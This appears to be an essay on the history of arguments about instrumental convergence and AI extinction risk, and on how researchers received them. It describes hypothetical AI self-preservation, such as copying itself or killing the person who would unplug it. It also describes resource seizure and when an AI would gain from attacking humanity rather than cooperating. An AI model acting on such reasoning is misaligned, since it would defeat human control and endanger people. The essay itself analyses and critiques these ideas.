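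An AI can have a reason to protect itself without fearing death. A robot whose goal is to win games can't win any while it is unplugged. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games if it stays on, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the roboticist will unplug it for good. That risk lowers its expected total by 100 wins, so it gains from any effective precaution that sacrifices fewer than 100, such as storing copies of itself in different places. If the roboticist kept trying to unplug it, Omohundro argued, the robot would look for a way to stop him permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the basic point and explained it to friends.

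The last drive is to acquire resources, by which Omohundro meant space, time, matter and energy that can do useful work. The robot could use money for chess books and tutors, and more computers to search more positions. Whether it earns or steals these things matters to it only if stealing would make it win less. The drive can also have good results, such as better solar power. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, had also counted creativity among the drives. The drive for resources partly explains why Bostrom's calculator might have a use for the whole solar system. Even with only one problem to solve, it could use more matter to check its answer again.

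Omohundro wanted designers to give such machines cooperative goals, and he wanted laws and enforcement to restrain them, as society restrains human sociopaths. He did not conclude that people should give up on the machines.

### Machines that would not resist

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post on a Utrecht University research blog, argues that the chess example fails because a chess program searches only chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. Being unplugged is not a position on the board, so the program cannot prefer to avoid it. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but the post concedes that a program able to consider actions in the wider world could find the tactics Omohundro feared. The disagreement is then about which kind of machine people will build. Holden Karnofsky had already made a similar objection in 2012, that Omohundro had assumed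 an agent from the start.

An agent can act in the world without caring how long it runs. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. A chess-playing robot trained this way would rather win five games than three before a noon shutdown. But it would have no preference between a future that ends at noon and one that ends at midnight, however many games it won in either. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, so it would have no reason to give up wins to make a late shutdown more likely.

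Thornley's agent violates completeness, the first condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that a rational agent need not obey expected utility theory. Neither point contradicts Omohundro's definition of a drive, since someone would have to choose Thornley's design and succeed in training it. But both weaken his claim that self-improvement pushes almost every system towards the same design. That claim rested on theory alone in 2008, whereas researchers can now test AI models for self-protection.

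### When taking pays better than trading

Mark Waser, who also wrote about how to make AI safe, accepted in 2008 that intelligent machines would be dangerous without precautions, but he thought Omohundro had left out some drives. He argued that cooperation and trade also help with almost any goal, and concluded that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". The chess robot, for example, needs opponents, electricity and spare parts, and people will supply them more readily if it does not rob banks.

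Waser's argument works as long as the robot needs people's goodwill. If it could make its own spare parts and take its own electricity, the same reasoning that had led it to trade could lead it to steal. Cooperating in order to play chess is also much less than most people mean by ethics, which is supposed to restrain the strong as well.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined machines that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such a machine has to compare cooperation with the whole gamble of an attack. If *p* is its chance of success, it gains by attacking only if

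*p* × U(success) + (1 − *p*) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the chess robot, a failed attack 0 and cooperation 60. The robot gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. If people offer it more computers and opponents, so that cooperation is worth 90, it gains only if that chance is above 90%. A weaker machine is therefore less dangerous, both because an attack is less likely to succeed and because the machine has less reason to try one.

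Shulman suggested that if nobody can make an AI reliably safe, people could at least build one whose demands are easy to satisfy, and make credible promises that leave it with less to gain from fighting. A robot whose goal is a thousand games a day would be easier to satisfy than one whose goal is as many games as possible. But an AI that expects to be much stronger next year can accept the bargain now and break it later, and people who foresee this have less reason to offer it.

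### The 2016 model

Bostrom called Omohundro's idea "instrumental convergence", the name usually used today. The idea is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed part of this idea mathematically. They wrote that anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious would find their theorems trivial.

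Their model divides the universe into *n* regions. The agent gives each region's state a score, and its utility is the sum:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent also has resources, including technology, and divides them among the regions at every step. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. Utility depends only on the final state, and the agent always chooses a plan that leads to the highest possible utility.

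An agent may not care about some region, such as a forest in the chess robot's case. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for such a region a "cheap lunch" if it eventually replaces all the resources it uses and yields more, as solar panels do once they have generated the energy used to make them. Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from the forest. If a cheap lunch in the forest would supply the resources for a result better than *u*, then every optimal plan takes resources from the forest. This follows because a plan that leaves the forest alone can do no better than *u* elsewhere, and the agent's score for the forest is the same whatever happens to it.

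An agent that cares a little about the forest may still cut it down. If the forest's condition can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the result still holds whenever the forest's resources would let the agent achieve utility greater than *u* + Δ elsewhere. A robot that values the forest at 20 wins will cut it down if doing so gets it 500 more wins.

They illustrated this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its own region contains 0000 and a neighbouring region, which it doesn't care about, contains 0110. The agent burns all four of the neighbouring bits, leaving XXXX, and uses the energy to turn its own region into 1111. If it instead valued each 1 in the neighbouring region twice as much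 as a 1 in its own, it would turn the neighbouring region into 1111, which would also be a loss for any inhabitants who preferred 0110.

An agent that can take both the asteroids and the Earth will do so, unless taking the Earth uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought this exception unlikely, since an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million more in living matter. The argument also answers the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought powerful machines would leave people alone because space holds so many resources.

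The result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent loses nothing permanently by taking resources. People, unlike trees, fight back, and the model allows the agent to trade with them if it gains more that way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accepted that Waser could be right about a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The agent is also practically omniscient, so the theorem does not show what a machine with limited computing power would discover or attempt. Because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on, the model can represent its death or self-improvement only crudely. The theorems are about gathering resources, and they give much less support to the claim that a machine would resist being switched off.

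They saw two ways to avoid the result: giving the agent a utility function that includes what people care about, or not building a maximiser. Herbert Simon had described an alternative to a maximiser in 1956, an agent that accepts any plan whose result is good enough. Such an agent may not be safe either, because it could accept a plan to build a powerful maximiser to do the job.

### How strong the claim has to be

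Philosophers have recently asked how much of this follows if nobody knows what an AI will want. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagined an agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. If Sia follows standard decision theory, she is somewhat more likely to keep her desires, to leave less to chance and to choose acts that give her more choices later. But Gallow found no general tendency to survive or gather resources. A randomly chosen desire may favour a world without Sia as easily as a world with her.

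A LessWrong reader objected that Gallow's models contain nothing like acquiring resources, which puts an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. Gallow replied that the decision theory was standard, and that anyone who disliked how he had assigned probabilities to Sia's desires should propose an alternative. He also noted that acts which open up more choices tend to leave more to chance, so two of his tendencies can conflict, and he had no idea which would usually outweigh the other. His result is a good answer to the claim that the drives follow from rationality alone. It is less reassuring about real machines, because companies choose goals like winning at chess or writing software rather than random ones, and a machine can't achieve those goals if it is switched off.

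In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the tendency to keep one's goals. Suppose the chess robot switches to checkers at noon. Until noon it does whatever chess requires, and after noon it no longer has a chess goal to neglect. They argue that it therefore never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. This may be true of rationality in the ordinary sense, but it is harder to apply to Omohundro's robot, which gives switching a low score before noon because few chess games would follow.

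Other critics accept that power is useful for many goals but deny that this is enough to support the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the modest claim that power is useful for many goals from the much stronger claim needed to conclude that AI systems would disempower humanity. Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences, including the mathematical ones, establishes the stronger claim.

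Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options would give an agent more power unless we know the agent's goals. An oil field and control of the world's chess tournaments are both forms of power, and the chess robot might well prefer the tournaments. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since control over almost everything would include both the oil field and the tournaments. The argument is therefore strongest for a machine far more powerful than everyone who might oppose it, but it does not show that such a machine will ever exist.

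## Why some technical readers were persuaded

Some programmers, AI researchers and mathematicians found the argument convincing, or at least too good to ignore. Because they were a self-selected group, their statements show which parts of the argument appealed to them, but not how convincing it was to technical readers in general. Several had been interested in such ideas for years, and nobody counted the engineers who read the same pages and were unmoved. Three reasons recur. The readers who were persuaded had seen software do what its programmers wrote rather than what they meant, they were comfortable with the mathematics of optimisation and decisions, and they were willing to follow an argument without data.

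### Looking for the bug

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer with a background in physics, was a founding engineer of Skype. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he came across an online essay by Yudkowsky in 2007, after selling his Skype shares. He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than a thousand of them, and put them in order on his phone. Reading them took most of a year. He then met Yudkowsky for four hours in a café near San Francisco and gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

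Tallinn reads an argument much as he would read code. In a conference interview, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), he explained that he looks for a bug and, if he can't find one, gives the argument some probability. Programming had taught him to notice when somebody has fully specified a thought and when they are using a metaphor to cover a gap. It had also taught him humility, because programmers are often sure what their code will do, then run it and find they were wrong. He was most persuaded by Good's idea that a machine might improve itself, which he encountered in Yudkowsky's blog posts.

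In a May 2011 phone call with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits". Karnofsky doubted that the Singularity Institute's work was useful. They discussed their reasons in the call, which was published as an edited transcript, and in the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn called intelligence "highly explosive", given what humans had done to the planet in 100,000 years. He found it hard to imagine that the world would not change completely if machines came to surpass people as people surpass insects. He offered no calculation, and "double digits" could mean anything from 10% to 99%. Karnofsky questioned whether a hard takeoff was likely, meaning a jump from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability too fast for people to react. Tallinn put the probability of that in double digits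 too, and suggested that they spend a day comparing their evidence.

He also worried about ordinary programming mistakes. He wrote that even a machine that only answered questions might destroy the world because of a bug in the program that used its answers or an ambiguity in the question.

Programmers have good reason to take this worry seriously. In 2013 Tom Murphy VII built a program that taught itself to play Nintendo games. To avoid losing at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. In 2010 a mutual-fund company's trading software left out a key variable and, according to Popular Science, caused the "flash crash", which briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares. These cases support the claim that people who build an AI could easily give it the wrong goal.

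But programmers also know from long experience that somebody usually notices a failure and fixes it. Murphy could switch his program off, and share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. The argument gets from a bug to extinction only if nobody can correct the machine, and in 2011 no programmer had any experience of such a machine. Tallinn filled this gap with self-improvement, the part of the argument that mattered most to him and that he could judge least from his work with software.

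Looking for bugs is also a weaker test of an argument in English than of a program, because a phrase like "far more intelligent" can change meaning between premises without producing an error message. By 2018 Tallinn had found other arguments with no visible bug. In one, neural networks reach roughly human level but remain too opaque to understand their own workings, so there is no immediate danger of a sudden jump in capability in a laboratory, but people are no longer the best planners on the planet. He gave this some probability as well, and said he missed the days when there was "just one fairly crisp idea" of what might go wrong.

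### Researchers who already thought in terms of optimisation

Shane Legg founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He had written his doctoral thesis on AIXI, his supervisor Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect AI. *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of his thesis defence from his university, USI, describes AIXI as a combination of optimal sequence prediction and decision theory. Roughly, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for 1/1,024 as much. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In the expected utility formula, these weights supply the probabilities, *P*, and the total reward supplies the values, *U*.

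No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. But anyone who has spent years studying it is used to thinking of a very intelligent machine as something that maximises a number. Many other readers found that idea the strangest part of the argument.

NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes a 2011 LessWrong interview with Legg, one of many experts whom the interviewer asked about AI risk. Asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, Legg said it depended on the definitions. He thought human-level AI was as likely as not by 2028. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of its arrival at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that someone had built the AI badly, so his figures are not a forecast of how likely AI is to kill everyone. But he did call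 AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

Legg accepted less of the argument than Tallinn did. He expected the people who understood a human-level AI to scale it up well beyond human level, and the machine to improve itself probably only after that. He thought its further progress might be very fast, or might be impossible because each addition of computing power brought less intelligence than the last. He wanted much more money for work on the risks, but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He also feared that large companies and governments could start an arms race if they began to panic in secret.

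Legg continued to build AI, and by 2017 he also led DeepMind's safety work, which included a "big red button" for stopping a machine that misbehaved. His interview is good evidence that someone with deep technical knowledge of AI could take the risk of extinction seriously, but it gives little support to any particular probability, since his estimate spanned a factor of ten.

Moshe Looks's endorsement is less informative. Tallinn told Karnofsky that Looks, whom he described as the lead AGI developer at Google, had urged AI developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This is a second-hand report of one sentence, and it doesn't specify what Looks thought Yudkowsky was right about. The programme from the Future of Humanity Institute (2011), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, lists Looks, Bostrom, Hassabis and Yudkowsky as speakers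 on the same January day, so the audience was hardly a typical group of AI developers. According to *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, Looks's own talk was about how enormous data sets might lead to statistical forms of "intelligence" very unlike the traditional idea of AI. If that description is accurate, he may have agreed with Yudkowsky without picturing a machine like AIXI.

A much larger audience met the argument in a textbook. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, dated 2010. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* puts the number of universities using the book at 1,200. Russell and Norvig listed six risks of AI. They gave a paragraph or two to each of the first five, which included unemployment and a loss of accountability, and 3.5 pages to the sixth,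 the possibility that success in AI might end the human race.

They saw three ways in which an AI could be more dangerous than ordinary software:

- It may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack.
- It may have the wrong utility function. Suppose its designers tell it to minimise human suffering, added up over time. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so every further year of human life adds to the total, and the best policy is to kill everyone as soon as possible.
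- Its learning may lead it to behave in ways that nobody intended. Russell and Norvig thought this the most serious of the three, and it was here that they brought in Good's intelligence explosion.

People who work on optimisation often found the argument for catastrophic risk easy to accept because many of them had seen a similar problem in their own work. A program that minimises a total will use any solution its programmers forgot to rule out, however absurd. This is a reason to expect trouble from a powerful maximiser, but it doesn't show that a powerful AI would be one. People whose training defines intelligence as choosing the best action may be too quick to assume that it would.

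Russell and Norvig also saw a difficulty in fixing a machine's values permanently. They wrote that a very powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to restore slavery. But an AI that could revise its values might notice that people kill insects partly because insect brains are so primitive, and conclude that it may kill people for the same reason. They presented Yudkowsky's chapter as a response to this difficulty. They described the challenge as "mechanism design", in which AI systems would evolve under "checks and balances" with utility functions that stayed friendly.

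A LessWrong reader thought Russell and Norvig's textbook misrepresented Yudkowsky by describing his proposal in terms of mechanism design and checks and balances. In economics, mechanism design means setting rules for many agents with different interests, and checks and balances likewise suggest several powers that restrain one another. Yudkowsky had treated such a balance only as a fallback. Another reader said an introductory book need not use every term precisely. The first reader replied that the book had already spent five pages explaining mechanism design, and concluded that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him. The objection seems right, though the first reader also thought the textbook's version might be the better idea.

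Russell and Norvig concluded that a program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its owner only wants it to play chess or prove theorems. They gave no probability of catastrophe, and a student could agree that safeguards were needed while still thinking extinction very unlikely.

### Multiplying three guesses

Many people who heard about the singularity thought it either obvious nonsense or one of humanity's central concerns. In January 2011 the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to work out which opinions were defensible when nobody had good data. He split Vinge's idea into three events:

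- A: within about 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they far surpass people.
- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

C requires B, and B requires A, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B)

where P(B | A) means the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen then suggested the lowest and highest values that a reasonable person might choose for each step, and a narrower range for someone with moderate views.

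| Step | Lowest | Highest | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(B given A) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(C given B) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Product, P(C) | 0.002 | 0.729 | 0.012 to 0.512 |

Nielsen argued that even a determined sceptic should allow a chance of 0.2%, while the keenest enthusiast should stop at about 73%. Moderate people would fall between 1% and 50%. He set the limits by asking what someone would have to know to go beyond them. To put A at 1%, a person would need a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, which he believed nobody had. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

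One reader, who was convinced that the singularity was "tosh", asked whether the same method would make belief in any teacup in the sky respectable. Nielsen replied that there are good reasons to give a teapot orbiting Saturn a tiny probability. Few spacecraft have gone there, and their engineers control the weight so strictly that they would notice a teapot. The reader wrote back that his "singularity-tosh-coefficient" had gone down somewhat. Nielsen's argument is well suited to weakening this kind of dismissal, because anyone who says "nonsense" has to defend a probability below 1 in 500. It can't turn the same person into a believer, because too little is known to justify a probability of either 1% or 99% for the first step. Nielsen told another commenter that he had not done the calculation to find out what he himself thought.

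The most persistent critic in the comments objected that the number of steps was arbitrary. Changing it changes the estimate, even with no new evidence about AI. If C given B is split into two steps, each between 0.2 and 0.9, its lowest value falls from 0.2 to 0.04, and the sceptic's answer drops from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. Ten steps at 0.1 each would give one in ten billion, while a single step with Nielsen's usual limits would give 10% to 90%.

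Nielsen answered that a sceptic who adds steps must consider what they imply together. If someone adds four conditions that a human-level computer must meet before it can operate freely, and gives each a probability of 0.5, they are claiming a 15 in 16 chance that people will keep such computers locked up once they exist. Yet almost no important technology has stayed locked up for long. This is a good reply, but it relies on the history of technology. The same kind of check could raise or lower the numbers in Nielsen's own three steps, so the method's reliability depends on the facts people use.

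Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was wary of accepting an argument because nobody had a good objection to it. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that the "argument from absence of counterarguments" loses force the further ahead one looks, and asked whether any pre-1950 prediction about the 21st century didn't now seem mostly quaint. His point applies to both Tallinn's search for bugs and Nielsen's sceptics. When nobody knows much about a subject, a mistaken argument may go unrefuted.

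Nielsen also calculated the probability of the singularity, not of catastrophe. A world that had abolished disease and ageing could count as C. The probability of catastrophe depends on a fourth factor, the probability that C is disastrous, which Yudkowsky's arguments about goals are meant to establish. If this is also between 0.1 and 0.9, the range becomes 0.02% to 66%, which rules out very little.

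Nielsen did come to believe in the danger, but partly for other reasons. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he wrote that he had worried about it in a low-key way since the 1980s and now thought the risk serious. He also thought the arguments on both sides "aren't very good", because the problem is so hard, and that people tend to change their minds when their friends do. He no longer liked putting a probability on doom, since the outcome depends on what people choose to do. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argued that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, such as a cult that wants to design a virus, whether or not the machine escapes control. His later belief therefore lends only limited support to the argument of the 2000s, which was that the machine would cause harm nobody wanted.

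### Deciding what to do about an uncertain danger

Tallinn did not think he needed to settle the probability before acting. He compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease, who tries whatever might help because doing nothing is worse. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the same call and was not convinced. When Tallinn compared their efforts to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they expected, and that the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. The disease comparison explains why someone who already believes the risk is large would act before being certain, but it gives no reason to believe in the risk.

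In May 2011, the mathematician John Baez published the last part of a long interview with Yudkowsky in *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*. Baez thought that self-improving AI "seems like a real possibility" and was very glad that Yudkowsky was working on its dangers. He also argued that if cautious people avoid a dangerous line of research, those who pursue it will be less cautious than average, so the first people to build a powerful AI may well underestimate the danger. But Baez was more worried about mass extinction and climate change, and he asked Yudkowsky how long AI would take to arrive.

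Yudkowsky answered that the date should not decide the matter. He argued that people choose badly between good causes because their feelings don't respond to scale. In one study, three groups were willing to pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds from oil ponds. Yudkowsky thought a rational altruist should compare causes by how much is at stake and how many people are already working on them. By that standard, he concluded, AI came first and Baez should not go into environmentalism. Baez replied "Ably argued!" and ended the interview.

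A reader of Baez's blog later asked him which charity he would give $100,000 to. He chose Médecins Sans Frontières because he was "pretty risk-averse", according to his answer reprinted in the LessWrong post *John Baez on charity*. He granted that some organisation with a small chance of doing enormous good was probably a better bet on average, but he had not done the work to find one he trusted. He added that averages matter most to someone who can make the same small bet many times, and that a person who "only lives once" need not always maximise expected utility.

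LessWrong readers objected that the utility function should already account for risk aversion. Suppose one charity will certainly save 100 lives and another has a 1% chance of saving 20,000, or 200 on average. A donor whose utility is the number of lives saved will choose the second. A donor whose utility is the square root of that number scores the first charity at 10 and the second at 0.01 × 141, or about 1.4, and will choose the first. Both donors maximise expected utility, so Baez could have made his choice without giving up the theory. But he would then have to explain why the last life saved should count for less than the first.

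Another reader told Baez that anyone who read the LessWrong essays and the Institute's publications would agree that AI mattered more than climate change. Baez replied that he had read most of them and had been interested in the possibility of a singularity since about 1980. The reader concluded that either the case was not strong or a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it in thirty years. Baez had understood the case well enough to accept that the danger was possible, but he still preferred to work on something else.

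## Why most AI researchers who were asked rejected the arguments

Tallinn and Legg were in a minority. Between 2008 and 2012, the main scientific society for AI convened a panel of leading researchers to consider where the field was heading, and a blogger sent experts questions, including one about human extinction. Most participants were unworried.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's members knew how AI worked. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 of them, including the chairs, and at least seven led the association at some point. They included Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built the Stanford car that crossed the Mojave, and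 Andrew Ng, who later built AI systems at Google.

The panel's members discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the association with that meeting but thought the situations very different. The biologists had suddenly learned to modify life and had halted some of their own research, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

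One of the panel's three subgroups considered fears that AI would run out of control. Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup wanted to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to turn attention to shorter-term problems.

Horvitz and Selman gave almost no reasons for this. They wanted scientists to share the rationale for their "overall comfort", but the closest they came to giving one themselves was the remark about disappointing progress. They traced the fears to novels, films and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity. They did not mention Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro. The panel did review earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so some members may have known Good's paper. But it is unclear whether anyone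 at Asilomar considered a machine that competently pursues a goal its makers got wrong.

The panel nevertheless asked for research that the worried authors would have welcomed, and its members were willing to prepare for a danger nobody had yet seen, at least if a human was behind it. They agreed that better ways to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could work out how likely each version was. A second subgroup wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also imagined malicious software that would study people over a long period and then secretly act against them. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had yet built such software, but the subgroup recommended working on defences before any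 criminal tried.

The Asilomar panel was not unanimous. David McAllester, one of its 19 members, has said that machines will certainly learn to design better versions of themselves one day, perhaps within a couple of decades, and has called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The panel is good evidence of what most leading researchers believed in 2009, but much weaker evidence that they were right, because their reasons are not available to check.

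### Kruel's questions

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing experts in 2011. He told them he was interviewing them for a community blog, and that he was not a journalist and had no academic post. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 interviewees and concludes that most found extinction implausible.

Kruel revised his questions, and *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints the last version. In it, he asks when AI will be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, how much harder it will be to build something substantially better, and whether AI will ever overwhelmingly outperform people at academic research. He then asks how likely such an AI is to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how important it is to study the risks before building one. The last question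 is about extinction.

Legg had answered an early version of that question, which took "badly done AI" for granted. Kruel defined this as an AGI that can modify itself and that is not provably safe, so someone who thought such a machine was 500 years away could still have given a high number. Few did:

| Respondent | Field | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Knowledge representation | "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." |
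| Monica Anderson | Language understanding | 0.00% |
| Michael Littman | Reinforcement learning | "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a tiny quantity |
| Tim Finin | Computer science | 0.001 |
| Paul Cohen | Models of human learning | "near zero" |
| Brandon Rohrer | Robotics | Below 1% |
| Peter Gacs | Theory of computation | Near 1% |
| Donald Loveland | Automated theorem proving | "Ultimately 95%", and not only through bad AI |

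Michael Dyer, who worked on language processing, gave no probability of extinction but thought it 100% certain that humans would lose their dominance. He expected that people would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

These answers are not a systematic survey, as Kruel admitted that he had no well-defined way of choosing people. He wrote to anyone with many citations or a good reputation, anyone he found by searching for terms like "reinforcement learning", and anyone LessWrong readers suggested. He published every answer he had permission to publish, but many experts declined. One said he was a roboticist, not a futurist, and another said he might be more forthcoming in a bar. AI Impacts calls its selection of the extinction answers arbitrary. Of the 27 interviewees whose forecasts were detailed enough to classify, AI Impacts counted 10 as AGI researchers,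 who were a tiny part of the field, and 13 as other AI researchers. Kruel also questioned people outside AI, including the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, but those two interviews never appeared on LessWrong.

The wording of the questions probably put some people off. The answer choices for how much money the problem needed were "less", "no more", "little more", "much more" and "vastly more", which one reader thought loaded. Another reader doubted that researchers would know what "provably friendly" meant. Gacs refused to estimate the chance of rapid self-improvement because the question "presupposes a particular sci-fi scenario".

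Some people were nevertheless eager to treat the interviews as reassurance. IIIM, Kristinn Thórisson's research institute in Iceland, wrote in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* that his answers and those of John Laird, another interviewee, had helped to dispel concerns and misconceptions about AI. The interviews are more useful as a record of the interviewees' reasons, which the Asilomar panel had left out.

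### Working with AI every day

Littman, then a professor at Rutgers University, sometimes used robots to show how his learning algorithms worked. After every demonstration, somebody asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. He compared the question to being asked whether he had stopped beating his wife. He thought people were already hypersensitive to the risks of AI but lacked the technical knowledge to judge them.

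Others complained that outsiders thought AI far more capable than it was. Leo Pape, who worked on robots and neural networks in Switzerland, blamed films and scientists who oversold their results. Dyer pointed out that Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could not read a children's story and explain what the characters wanted. An expert who asked not to be named thought the field had reached an impasse that only a new Newton or Einstein could end, though AI might meanwhile get very good at predicting which films people wanted to watch.

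Eyal Dechter made the same appeal to experience in *Is AI scary?* (January 2013), after the philosopher Huw Price had written in the *New York Times* about the dangers of a singularity. Price argued that biology had produced human intelligence with the "glop inside our skulls", so people could in principle learn to do the same artificially. He allowed that this might prove impossible or take a very long time, but asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on that. Dechter was "not remotely worried". He had worked for many months on an AI algorithm with something evolutionary about it, and felt that this experience made his pessimism about progress informed.

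Months of frustration are a good reason to expect a long wait, but they are little evidence of what a machine would do if somebody eventually got it to work, which was what Kruel had asked. Cohen, for example, put the chance of extinction near zero "from where I sit today", but he was also quite sure that a machine able to read and understand what it read would become "vastly more generative than humans" in days, weeks or months. He was reassured because such a machine was still far out of reach, and because he thought people were more likely to destroy themselves by fighting over water and land. Anyone reassured by the first reason ought to have become more worried as AI improved.

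### Intelligence as more than one thing

Hayes, a former president of the AAAI, would not give a date for "human-level" AI because he thought the phrase meaningless. He wrote that intelligence is too complicated to measure on a single scale, as if it were sea level. Computers had been superhuman at calculation for decades and were hopeless at other things. A self-driving car would drive better than a human because it would have no lapses in attention, but it would not be an artificial human. William Uther, another computer scientist, observed that machines could beat the best humans at chess but could not tidy a child's messy bedroom.

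Uther also asked whether a laboratory with 50 researchers has greater-than-human intelligence. If it does not, he was unsure that AI ever would. If it does, he asked why laboratories had not been designing ever-smarter laboratories, leading to runaway growth in intelligence. He offered this as a puzzle rather than a proof, and allowed that the process might already be under way.

This objection does answer the argument, or at least Yudkowsky's scale from amoebas to Einstein. Without such a scale, describing a machine as "far more intelligent than people" is too vague to show what it could do. But a machine could be dangerous without being better than people at everything. A LessWrong reader replied to Littman that chess had turned out not to need human-level intelligence, and that destroying the world might not either, because a machine would only have to be good enough at physics and engineering.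 After another reader made a similar suggestion, Kruel changed his question to ask about AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)". Hayes's own example, the self-driving car, surpasses people at one task with practical consequences. His point makes the argument harder to state, but it leaves open whether some uneven mixture of abilities would be enough to make a machine dangerous.

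Hayes had a separate reason for answering zero. He saw no reason to think that a manufactured system would have any feelings about people, or any lust for power, unless somebody deliberately built them in. He pictured an "unworldly boffin" who answers questions and otherwise just wants to be left alone to think. This exasperated several LessWrong readers, because the machine Yudkowsky described has no feelings about people either, and a machine that wants to think could think more if it had more computers. When a reader complained that the interviewees seemed not to know Omohundro's paper, Kruel doubted that it would have changed their minds. He found it unconvincing himself because he thought Omohundro had assumed the kind of machine that would behave badly.

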